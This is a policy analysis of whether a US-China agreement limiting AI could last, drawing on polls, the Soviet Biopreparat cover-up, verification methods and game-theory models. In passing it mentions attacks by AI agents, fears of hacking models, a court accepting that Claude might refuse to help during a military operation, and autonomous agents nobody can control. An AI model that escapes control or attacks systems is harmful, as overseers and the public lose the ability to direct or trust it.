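If Snyder and Borghard are right that people care mostly about a policy's substance, what voters think of AI matters more than whether they value consistency. Americans have become hostile to AI. In the NBC exit poll of November 2026, two-thirds of voters said that AI would harm society more than help it, according to NDTV Profit. In an NBC poll that March, 57 percent of registered voters had said that AI's risks outweighed its benefits and 34 percent had said the opposite, according to Newsmax's *Poll* (2026). The polls used different questions and groups of people, so the gap between them isn't a reliable measure of how far opinion moved.

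An October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos found a narrower split, with 57 percent calling AI bad for society and 42 percent calling it good. Republicans were almost evenly divided. A third of Americans saw a high risk that AI would lead to human extinction, and 73 percent saw a high risk that it would hack secure computer systems, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. So a president who let a lab break an agreement by building a powerful hacking model would be allowing something most voters already fear.

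None of these questions mentioned an agreement with China. Voters might dislike AI and still want to stay ahead. In an April Fox News poll, reported in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, competitiveness with other countries was the only subject on which more voters thought AI helped (38 percent) than hurt (32 percent). A president who said he was breaking a limit to stop China from winning would be appealing to one of the few things voters like about AI.

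Voters also need an alternative party to support. In March, 20 percent of voters preferred the Republicans on AI and 19 percent preferred the Democrats, while most of the rest saw no difference or thought neither party was doing well. Unless one party commits to keeping an agreement, voters angry about a breach will have no clear way to punish it.

So far, voters have reacted most strongly to what they can see. Large majorities opposed a data center in their community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), and 43 cities voted to restrict them. Voters can see a data center being built nearby, but they can't tell what models a lab trains inside it.

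### What Chinese surveys can and can't show

Chinese people seem to be much more positive about AI than Americans. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of Chinese respondents said AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. The public relations firm Edelman reported in 2025 that 72 percent of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32 percent in the United States.

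These surveys predate both the American polls from 2026 and that year's attacks by AI agents. Ipsos interviewed people online and warns that its Chinese respondents are more urban, educated and wealthy than the general population. It also asked about products, and someone who likes a chatbot may still want limits on much more powerful models.

Some respondents may also have given the answer that seemed safest. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg tested this in 2019 with a method that hides each person's answer from the interviewer. They found that direct questions overstated Chinese citizens' support for the government by about 25 percentage points. The distortion is probably smaller for AI, which is a less sensitive subject than the party, but people may still hesitate to criticize a technology they know the government is promoting.

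Even allowing for a large error, the Chinese public is probably more favorable to AI than the American public. If so, Xi would face little public pressure to keep a limit on AI, and the local officials who have paid for data centers would be glad to see it end.

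## Would limits on companies leave secret government projects untouched?

A limit that applied only to companies would leave both governments free to train the same models themselves. An agreement could cover state projects too, but each government would then need a way to detect the other's secret ones, which can be very hard. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, then built a weapons program with tens of thousands of staff, and Western governments didn't learn its true size until 1989.

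### What existing rules leave out

Two of the best-known sets of AI rules exempt national security. The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever runs them (Article 2(3), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*). The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which the United States signed in 2024, excludes "matters relating to national defence" and lets governments leave out work that protects their national security interests.

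*Recital 24* of the EU AI Act justifies excluding military AI partly on the grounds that international law is a better place for rules on it. But international proposals often leave out military AI as well. For example, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying whether countries regulate AI properly, but only for civilian uses.

If an agreement between the United States and China had a similar exemption, a government that discovered the other's military training run couldn't claim a breach. The exemption could also move work into government projects. A lab that couldn't lawfully train its next model for customers might still train it for the army. Its researchers could then keep working on the most capable models only through government contracts, and the state could rent the chips that the limit had left idle.

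The American military still relies mostly on commercial models, so the gap would matter most once the government began training its own.

### How the Soviet Union hid Biopreparat

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union helped to write, banned its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, with no exemption for militaries. But the convention didn't allow inspections, as *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases* notes. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

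President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in 1969. According to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Moscow expanded its own at about the same time because Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, persuaded the Communist Party's leaders that genetic engineering could produce new weapons. Several former weapons scientists said the work didn't interest him and he used it to gain political power and steer money to scientists he favored. He reportedly complained that the party would never pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support".

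Soviet officials also doubted that the Americans had stopped. Foreign journalists had watched the United States destroy its stocks, but when a Soviet delegation toured a former American weapons facility in August 1972, its leader complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told weapons scientists that the American program was continuing. Zilinskas thought some senior intelligence officials probably knew this was false but had little reason to correct a belief that brought in funding.

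In 1973 and 1974 the Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat, which appeared to be a civilian biotechnology organization. Davis (1999) estimated in *Nuclear blindness* that it had 52 sites and at least 50,000 employees at its height, and that the Defense Ministry's own facilities employed about 15,000 more. Civilian work never made up much more than 15 percent of the activity at any Biopreparat site. Across the whole system, at least nine sites could each produce hundreds of tons of biological weapons agent. The Federation of American Scientists gives a lower estimate of 25,000 to 32,000 people for the military and civilian laboratories together.

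An accident nearly exposed the military side of the program. In the spring of 1979, workers at a military plant in Sverdlovsk removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and didn't replace it, and anthrax spores escaped. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* cites Soviet reports of 96 cases and 66 deaths, while *Syndromic Surveillance for Influenzalike Illness in Ambulatory Care Setting* gives 77 confirmed cases and 68 deaths. Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

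The United States raised the outbreak as a possible treaty breach in 1980, but Western scientists disagreed for more than a decade about whether contaminated meat had caused it. In 1994 a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

Insiders did more than the accident to reveal the program. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. He described an effort ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to FAS. When British and American experts first visited Biopreparat in January 1991, they met denials and found laboratories that staff had stripped of equipment. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of the organization, defected in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had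 broken the convention.

Despite his admission, Britain and the United States were still challenging Russia about the program in 1993. Davis wrote in 1999 that Western experts had been unable to visit the Defense Ministry's sites. Under President Vladimir Putin, Russian officials have gone back to claiming that the Soviet program was purely defensive.

### American state projects

Some of the US government's classified AI work is publicly known. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI has also put a model on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, for classified research. In both cases the government is using models that companies trained. But in October 2025 the Energy Department announced plans for Solstice, a scientific supercomputer near Chicago with 100,000 Nvidia chips, which would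 be large enough to train a powerful model.

Some advisers want the government to go much further. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most mental work). The commission published little evidence that China had such a program. In the 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang objected that China would probably notice such an American project and try to sabotage it.

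The Pentagon has also resisted limits set by a company. Anthropic's contract terms barred using its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on using it for any lawful purpose, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labeled the company a supply chain risk.

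On August 27 a federal judge in California found that Hegseth had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. But on September 25 an appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled two to one for the Pentagon, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

The appeals case involved a different law, which requires only a reasonable fear of harm, not a bad motive, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The judges accepted that Claude might refuse to help during a military operation. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

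The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about how the military uses a model, and a president could accept limits in a treaty that the Pentagon refused in a contract. But Beijing has good reason to conclude that a lab's own rules wouldn't stop the US government from doing something an agreement allowed. The dispute also made some of the military's use of AI public. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cited a Washington Post report that the Pentagon was still using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran.

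### Chinese state projects

A limit that applied only to companies might not cover China's several large public AI institutes, which include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen. In 2021 the Beijing academy announced Wu Dao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters and was one of the largest models in the world. Companies have since built China's best-known models, but these institutes have the staff to run a state project.

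The Chinese military has its own research bodies, such as the Academy of Military Sciences and the National University of Defense Technology, but like the Pentagon, it also uses models that companies developed. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers from the academy and other institutions had adapted Llama, a model that the American company Meta lets anyone download, to answer questions on military intelligence. In 2021 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated from public purchasing records, which don't include classified purchases, that the Chinese military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI.

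China has kept quiet about some of its most powerful computers. In 2015 the United States restricted chip sales to a Chinese defense university because it believed the university's supercomputers supported nuclear weapons work. By 2021 China had reportedly built two machines faster than any on the public ranking of supercomputers, but it hadn't submitted either for ranking. Outsiders learned about one partly because Chinese scientists published research done on it.

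Nobody has published good evidence that either government is secretly training a model as capable as the leading commercial ones. That is only mildly reassuring, because in 1988 nobody had published good evidence of the size of Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program.

### How visible would a large project be?

A secret AI project would need far more electricity than a secret biology laboratory. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips (the Blackwell Ultra generation) draws about 130 kilowatts, or 1.8 kilowatts per chip including the rest of the server. Cooling and other losses add perhaps 20 percent. So 100,000 chips would need

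100,000 × 1.8 kW × 1.2 = 216 MW

That is about as much electricity as 180,000 American homes use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, puts the power use of 100,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips at about 130 megawatts.

A local grid operator could hardly miss a new customer drawing 216 megawatts, but that is only about 0.02 percent of China's electricity use, and some factories draw as much. Power use is also becoming a weaker sign of a secret data center. MIRI's study reports that each year chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the year before. If that continues, computing that takes 216 megawatts today will take about 53 in three years.

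| Sign | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | Large purchases, or chips missing from the records | Incomplete sales records, growing Chinese production |
| **Electricity** | A large new user of power | Other industries use as much |
| **Buildings** | Construction, cooling equipment, power lines | Doesn't show what the computers are doing |
| **Staff** | The purpose of the project | Few people need to know |

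Chips are probably the best place to start looking for secret government projects, because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Supplier records have exposed a secret program before. In 1995 UN inspectors learned that Iraq had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals needed, and Iraq then admitted to having made biological weapons. But current AI chip records have large gaps. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips into China in 2024.

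Buildings are hard to hide from satellites. In 2021 American researchers using commercial satellite images found more than 100 missile silos under construction in the Chinese desert. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study from the research institute RAND, says satellite images, including infrared ones, could help find hidden data centers, especially when combined with inspections. But according to MIRI's study, some methods for finding underground construction don't show whether it is a data center.

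Staff could reveal the most, but an AI project would need far fewer people than Biopreparat did. If Biopreparat employed an average of 25,000 people in the 15 years before Pasechnik left, it had one senior defector in 375,000 person-years of work. An AI project with 2,000 staff would accumulate 6,000 person-years in three years, so at the same rate the chance of a senior defector would be about 1.6 percent.

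One defection is a very poor basis for estimating a rate, and AI researchers today have many more foreign contacts than Soviet biologists had. Spies can also be more effective than defectors. Soviet agents inside the Manhattan Project told Moscow about the atomic bomb before the United States had tested one. But China killed or imprisoned more than a dozen CIA informants between 2010 and 2012, according to a 2017 New York Times report.

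Together, these signs would probably reveal a huge new site that a government had built only for a secret project. They would be much less useful if the government did the work in an already known data center. Inspectors would need to get inside to find out what its computers were training.

### What verification researchers say is ready

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* groups verification methods by what they require from the suspected country. Satellites and informants require little or no cooperation. Inspections require the country's permission, and some other methods require special rules for AI hardware.

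Governments could almost immediately use the methods that need no cooperation. MIRI's study estimated that human sources, including whistleblowers and interviews by international officials, could be in use in less than a year. It found that many of the ideal technical methods weren't yet feasible, but argued that countries could often make up for this by giving inspectors more access.

RAND's study describes six layers of verification that could back one another up. One relies on security features built into the chips, and two use separate monitoring devices attached to them. The other three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programs. The study found that engineers had yet to build or properly test many of the technologies. According to the study, some ways of finding undeclared data centers also become less effective as developers get better at training a model across many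 smaller sites. Whistleblowers and records of who has owned each chip could still work in that case.

Even a finished chip feature might not satisfy both sides. American companies design most of the best AI chips, so Beijing would worry that a feature meant for verification also let Washington spy on Chinese computers or switch them off. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks of that kind in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had hidden controls.

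The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the design of nuclear plants, and RAND's researchers suggested checking data centers the same way to make sure they have no hidden rooms. But before 1991, IAEA inspectors mostly checked material that governments had declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons program during those years, partly at a site the inspectors regularly visited. The agency later gained wider powers to look for undeclared work, but only in countries that accept them.

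*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines five types of AI agreement under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which produced the report, said an ideal verification system would show one country that another was following the rules while protecting both countries' most important secrets. No such system exists yet for AI, so for now better verification mostly means letting inspectors see more.

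### Why inspections could expose military secrets

A government may find it unacceptable to let inspectors see more. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a country is complying, but not so much that its rival gains a military advantage. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argued that this problem is the main reason countries so seldom agree to limit their weapons. They found it in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers in the Cold War.

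A version of the earlier game illustrates the problem. Mutual restraint is worth 4, cheating is worth 5 and mutual racing is worth 2. Inspectors have a chance t of catching a cheating country before it gains anything, in which case both sides race. Inspections also reveal military secrets, which lowers each country's score by c × t.

Both countries bear that cost whether or not they cheat, so it doesn't affect the decision. Leaving it out, restraint is worth 4 and cheating is worth 5(1 − t) + 2t, so restraint is at least as good when t is 1/3 or more. But a government will accept the agreement only if it is worth at least as much as racing, which is worth 2. That means 4 − ct must be at least 2, so t can't exceed 2/c.

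| Damage from full exposure (c) | Inspection needed to deter cheating | Most inspection a government would accept | Agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **4** | 0.33 | 0.50 | Yes |
| **6** | 0.33 | 0.33 | Barely |
| **8** | 0.33 | 0.25 | No |

In the last row, no level of inspection satisfies both conditions, even though both governments would prefer mutual restraint to racing and perhaps neither intends to cheat.

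Iraq's fears were partly justified. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi security services. A Chinese or American general would have similar worries about letting inspectors into a data center, where they might learn which weapons the army was designing with AI, steal a model, or work out which buildings to bomb in a war.

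AI is especially hard to limit by agreement because inspectors can't easily tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and because it is deeply embedded in both the armed forces and the economy. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argued that both features make agreements harder to design. When the uses look alike, inspectors have to examine more closely, and when the technology is widespread, they see more that has nothing to do with the agreement.

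Negotiators have sometimes protected secrets by letting inspectors count something without examining it. Under New START, Russia and the United States could cover the warheads on a missile so that inspectors saw how many there were but not how they were built. Counting the chips in a data center would reveal less than inspecting the software they run, but it wouldn't show whether a permitted number of chips was training a forbidden model.

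The damage from exposure, c, also differs between sites. If c is 4 for a commercial data center and 8 for a military one, the two governments could agree to inspect the first but not the second, which would leave military projects unchecked, as a limit on companies alone does. They could narrow this gap by capping the number of advanced chips each military may have and checking deliveries at the chip factories instead of entering the bases. Each side would still have a secret AI program, but if the chip records were accurate, the other would know roughly how large it could be.

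## What does each government infer from the other's domestic politics?

Chip records and inspections can help show whether a rival is cheating now, but they can't show what its next government will do. To judge that, each government has to watch the other's domestic politics. Chinese scholars talk mostly about whether American policy will last, while American officials talk mostly about whether they could catch China cheating. Better inspections would help with the American worry but not the Chinese one.

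### What a clean inspection proves

Bayesian updating means revising a probability according to how likely the new evidence would have been under each explanation. Suppose Washington sees a 0.9 chance that a Chinese promise will last and a 0.72 chance that nobody in China is cheating now. The chance of compliance is then 0.9 × 0.72 = 0.648, just under the trust threshold of 0.67. Inspectors who would catch cheating 60 percent of the time and never raise a false alarm then visit China and find nothing.

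Imagine 100 countries in the same position. The 72 honest ones all pass. The inspectors catch about 17 of the 28 cheats and miss about 11, so 72 of the 83 countries that pass are honest:

0.72 / (0.72 + 0.28 × 0.4) = 0.865

The chance of compliance rises to 0.9 × 0.865, or 0.78, and restraint becomes worth choosing. But if persistence is only 0.6, the same clean inspection raises the chance from 0.43 to 0.52, which is too low to justify restraint.

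| Clean inspections | Chance of no cheating now | Compliance if persistence is 0.9 | Compliance if persistence is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| **1** | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| **2** | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| **3** | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.59 |

The last column can never exceed 0.6, however many inspections follow, because nobody can inspect a decision that a future government hasn't made yet. The table's assumption that inspections are independent is optimistic, because a state that hid a data center from the first inspectors would probably hide it from the next ones too.

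The same rule applies to speeches, laws and elections. Friendly statements are usually weak evidence that a government will keep to the limits, because a government that planned to cheat would make them too.

### Signals that cost something

A signal is more convincing if the sender gives up or risks something by sending it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to do this. They can tie their hands, by exposing themselves to political penalties if they back down ("audience costs"), or sink costs, by spending money now on something like mobilizing troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands. He acknowledged that this logic doesn't seem to work in every real case.

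In an AI agreement, a president could tie his hands by asking Congress to write the limit into law. A government could sink costs by paying to install monitoring equipment in its own data centers. But expense alone isn't reassuring, because spending $100 billion on new data centers is also a costly signal, and it shows a determination to race. A signal builds trust only if sending it would hurt a government that plans to cheat more than one that plans to comply.

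Kydd (2000) found that two trustworthy governments can use such signals to reassure each other if trustworthy governments are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) describes a version of his model in which two governments play first for small stakes and then for larger ones. A trustworthy government gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from cheating, and an untrustworthy one gets the reverse. Either kind gets 0 if both compete and −1 if it cooperates alone.

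Let t be the chance, in each government's eyes, that the other is trustworthy, and let s be the size of the first deal relative to the second. If t is below one half, these payoffs imply that only trustworthy governments cooperate in the first round when

2t ≤ s ≤ 2t / (1 − 2t)

If t is 0.2, the first deal has to be worth between 40 and 67 percent as much as the second. If it is worth less, an untrustworthy government may cooperate at first so that it can cheat on the bigger deal. If it is worth more, a trustworthy government is too afraid of being cheated to take part. If t is 0.1, the range shrinks to between 20 and 25 percent, so negotiators who start with very little trust have little room for error.

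By this reasoning, the channel for reporting AI incidents may be too small a first step to show much about whether a government can be trusted. A government that planned to break a later cap on training would lose little by reporting accidents. A temporary ceiling on the largest training runs would be a better test, because an untrustworthy government would have to give up something it wanted.

People seem to learn less from such signals than the model predicts. When Yoder and Haynes had people play the game in a laboratory, trustworthy players identified each other best at intermediate stakes, but they cooperated much less often than they should have. Low initial trust was also a bigger obstacle than in Kydd's theory. In *Quick on the Draw*, Kim (2022) reports a survey experiment in which members of the American public took other countries' aggressive actions as evidence of deep hostility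 but doubted their conciliatory ones. If officials think the same way, one hostile act could undo several friendly ones.

A government that is too distrustful to make the first concession abroad can sometimes signal its intentions through domestic policy. Roseanne McManus and her coauthors argue that domestic policies are often more useful than arms reductions for building trust between rivals, because they indicate a state's intentions without letting its rival exploit it, according to Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*. For example, Mikhail Gorbachev released dissidents and loosened censorship before he signed the INF Treaty in December 1987, and these reforms helped convince American officials that he was a different kind of Soviet leader.

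A law requiring AI labs to report serious incidents to their own government would be useful at home whatever the rival did, unlike a cap on training, which the rival could take advantage of.

### What Chinese officials and scholars say

Chinese officials rarely say in public that they distrust an American president they are negotiating with. On September 28, 2026, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the AI dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" and said China was ready to continue it, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. He added that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI. His remarks don't show whether Beijing expects the United States to keep its promises.

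Scholars are more candid. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told Ng in November that "we must prevent bilateral relations from being held hostage by domestic politics", and he warned of renewed anti-China feeling in Washington. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said that frequent summits become valuable when they build enough institutional capacity that presidents no longer have to step into every dispute. Both men were describing the problem of how to make cooperation last, but Zhu also said the summit would not alter the United States' basic choice to compete with China and that "we need not harbour excessive illusions", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

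Outside analysts think Beijing prefers Trump to the likely alternatives. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, called him "Xi's best option". William Yang of the International Crisis Group said Beijing saw possible trouble ahead because Democrats were signaling that they would press for stricter chip controls when the new Congress meets in January. If these analysts are right, Xi has reason to reach an agreement soon but also to doubt that it would last.

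### Does polarization make the United States look unreliable?

Myrick (2022), in *The reputational consequences of polarization for American foreign policy*, tested how the divide between American parties affects foreigners' confidence in the United States. In October 2018 she surveyed about 2,000 adults in the United Kingdom. One group read that Republicans and Democrats increasingly disagreed about policy, another read that they increasingly disliked each other, and a third read nothing about polarization. All three groups then rated six statements about the United States on a seven-point scale.

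Reading about policy disagreements made people 7 percentage points more likely to disagree that the United States would be a reliable future partner. It also made them less willing to see Britain join new agreements with the United States. But their confidence in existing American commitments didn't fall by a statistically significant amount. Reading about mutual dislike had no significant effect on any answer. So respondents seem to have worried more that policy would change with the party in power than that Americans were angry with one another.

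The effects were small, and the study was about an ally's public. Myrick chose Britain as a hard test because opinions there were fairly settled, and she expected stronger effects in countries with weaker ties to the United States. But Chinese officials already follow American politics closely, so they would learn nothing new from a reminder that the parties disagree. Any doubts this disagreement causes may already be part of their views.

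Distrust doesn't necessarily lead to aggression. *Domestic Polarization and International Rivalry* (Myrick and Wang, 2024) found no robust evidence that foreign rivals became more hostile toward the United States after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. American divisions may therefore make Beijing less willing to sign an agreement, but not more confrontational.

### What American officials say about China

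The doubts American officials express in public are mainly about Chinese secrecy. Sacks said in September that the United States couldn't verify Chinese restraint. In February the State Department accused China of hiding a nuclear test, which reflected the same fear. Both statements also helped the administration justify policies it already wanted, so they don't only reflect what officials believe.

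Others in Washington doubt China's aims. US intelligence agencies judged in their March 2025 annual threat assessment that China had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. A government with that goal might gain more from cheating than from mutual restraint, which would make it untrustworthy in Kydd's sense. Beijing could conclude the same about the United States from Trump's remark that whoever wins superintelligence wins.

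Bessent has focused on dangers the two countries share. After the September summit, he suggested that the AI dialogue could cover autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. Neither country would gain much from letting terrorists acquire such weapons, so cooperation on these subjects requires less trust than a cap on training would.

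### Three signals from November 2026

The chip controls of November 16 cost American companies money, so they are good evidence that Washington is willing to accept losses to stay ahead. Beijing could conclude that warm summits don't restrain American policy. It could also conclude that Trump was holding his officials back. He had reportedly put off tougher limits, and when asked about divisions in his administration he said, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there", according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. He also suggested that Nvidia might sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

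Garcia Herrero said that officials in Beijing saw the curbs as a product of those divisions, and that they needed to negotiate with the friendlier members of Trump's team. Those members may be hard to identify. Bessent, who led the AI talks, had complained a week earlier that the Commerce Department was too slow to restrict certain Nvidia chips, and his department helped draft the new rule.

None of this is strong evidence about whether the United States would keep an agreement on AI. A president who intended to comply might still want the largest possible lead beforehand, in case the deal collapsed.

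American officials also had to interpret China's response. Beijing threatened countermeasures on November 17, but its account of the summit two days later did not mention chips. Xi may value stable relations enough to tolerate the new rule, or he may be waiting to retaliate until after he meets Trump in Miami.

In a speech in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump seemed to reject any limits on AI. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," he told Asia-Pacific leaders, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). If "anything" includes a deal with Xi, the joint guardrails he announced the next day can't restrict AI much.

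But the word "globalist" may be important, because Trump could reject China's wish for the United Nations to lead on AI and still make a private bargain with Xi. In the same speech, he said AI had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management, and Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit* treated that warning as equally important.

His administration does accept some international arrangements. Four days earlier, it had signed a declaration with nine partner countries on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. China was not among them, so Beijing could infer that the US government accepts rules when they strengthen its own side.

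Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". A Chinese official might read this as flattery, as a sincere offer to protect the relationship from hawks in Washington, or as advice to settle quickly, since Trump has about two years left. Xi similarly told Trump that the guiding role of diplomacy between heads of state was "irreplaceable". An American official could read that as a courtesy to a president who likes personal diplomacy, or as a sign that China's restraint would depend on Xi.

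### Is American politics changeable and Chinese politics opaque?

The common contrast between a visible but changeable American system and a stable but hidden Chinese one is partly right. A rival can read American bills, court rulings and polls, and sometimes the opposition even writes to it. *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics* (Myrick 2026) describes how, while Obama was negotiating the Iran nuclear deal, Senator Tom Cotton sent Iran's leaders an open letter saying that a later Republican president could easily reverse it. Trump later reversed the deal.

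But some American policies hardly change. Myrick lists investment in technological competitiveness among the areas where both parties still broadly agree, and both Biden and Trump made it a priority. Beijing can therefore be fairly sure that the next president will compete with China on AI, but much less sure that he or she will keep a promise to hold back. American policy can also change without an election, as it did when Trump loosened the chip rules and then tightened them again.

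China's leadership has been more stable than its policies. Xi has led the party since 2012, but he abandoned zero-Covid in a matter of weeks and, if the American account is right, let his hacking pledge lapse. The government does make some information public. It publishes five-year plans and draft regulations, and on the day of the Shenzhen summit it released an account of the talks before the White House did.

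Outsiders usually can't see how Chinese leaders reach a decision or what they privately think. Mint reported that when Trump claimed Xi liked the term "super intelligence", China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", which neither confirmed nor denied the claim.

A year without a scandal tells a government more when the rival country is more open. Suppose each government again starts with a 0.72 chance that the other isn't cheating. If American journalists, employees and congressional committees would expose cheating in a given year 60 percent of the time, a year without a scandal raises Beijing's estimate to 0.865, as a clean inspection would. If outsiders would discover Chinese cheating only 20 percent of the time, a quiet year raises Washington's estimate only to 0.76.

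Beijing might still trust Washington less than Washington trusts Beijing. If American persistence is 0.6 and Chinese persistence is 0.9, the chance of compliance after that quiet year is 0.52 for the United States and 0.69 for China. These numbers are invented, and an American who remembered Hong Kong might put Chinese persistence well below 0.9. If Beijing put the chance that nobody was cheating at 0.865, it would need to raise its estimate of American persistence to about 0.77 before restraint was worth choosing. Another year without a scandal wouldn't raise the estimate that far, but support for the agreement from both parties' presidential candidates in 2028 might.

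## Which kinds of agreement survive weak political support at home?

The 2028 presidential candidates may never back an AI agreement, so negotiators may want one that can last without their support. Short terms and a limited right to pause make an agreement less dependent on lasting political support. If both countries move in small, matched steps, each loses less if the other breaks its word. Limits are also easier to enforce when companies can comply and still make money. But these features do little to expose secret state projects, and the agreements that need the least political support usually set the weakest limits.

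### Short terms with renewal

In *The Continent of International Law*, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied a random sample of international agreements and found that most have an end date, including just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80 percent of the economic ones. Yet many scholars assume that governments make promises credible by tying their own hands, which suggests that good agreements should be permanent.

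Koremenos (2005) argued in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* that an agreement's end date works as insurance, because governments can't predict how a promise will affect them later. A government that does badly out of a deal can wait for the end date and renegotiate instead of breaking the deal. Koremenos (2019) later argued that under common conditions the end date makes the promise credible.

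If a government has a 10 percent chance each year of abandoning a limit on AI, it has an 81 percent chance of keeping a two-year promise and a 35 percent chance of keeping a ten-year one. The rival can trust the shorter promise more, but benefits less from it.

The science and technology agreement that the United States and China signed in 1979 has survived partly by becoming narrower. The two governments usually renewed it for five years at a time, under presidents of both parties. In 2023 and 2024 they agreed only to six-month extensions, and it lapsed in August 2024. That December they renewed it for five years, but the new version covers only basic research and excludes sensitive technologies such as AI.

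New START shows the risk of a fixed term. The treaty allowed only one extension, of up to five years. Biden and Putin used it in 2021, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement. The current US-China trade truce has an even shorter term, ending on January 10, 2027, according to Ng, so officials have to keep renegotiating it.

The two governments may also want different terms. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state expecting to become stronger will demand either an easier exit or a larger share of the benefits. If Beijing expects to catch up in chips, it has reason to prefer a short agreement, while Washington has reason to want a lasting one.

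### Escape clauses

An escape clause lets a government stop complying temporarily, under conditions the parties have set in advance. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner studied such clauses in *The optimal design of international trade institutions* (2001), using a model in which two governments repeatedly set trade barriers and neither can predict how much political pressure it will face. They found that agreements with an escape clause last longer and are easier to reach. A government that uses the clause has to accept a penalty. If the penalty is too small, governments will use the clause all the time, and if it is too large, a government under severe political pressure will break the agreement instead.

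Allowing limited exits can help an agreement last. Suppose each of two governments has a 10 percent chance every year of a political crisis that makes it stop complying. Without an escape clause, one crisis ends the agreement, so its chance of lasting ten years is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. If an escape clause lets the agreement survive four out of five crises, the chance rises to 0.98²⁰, or about 67 percent.

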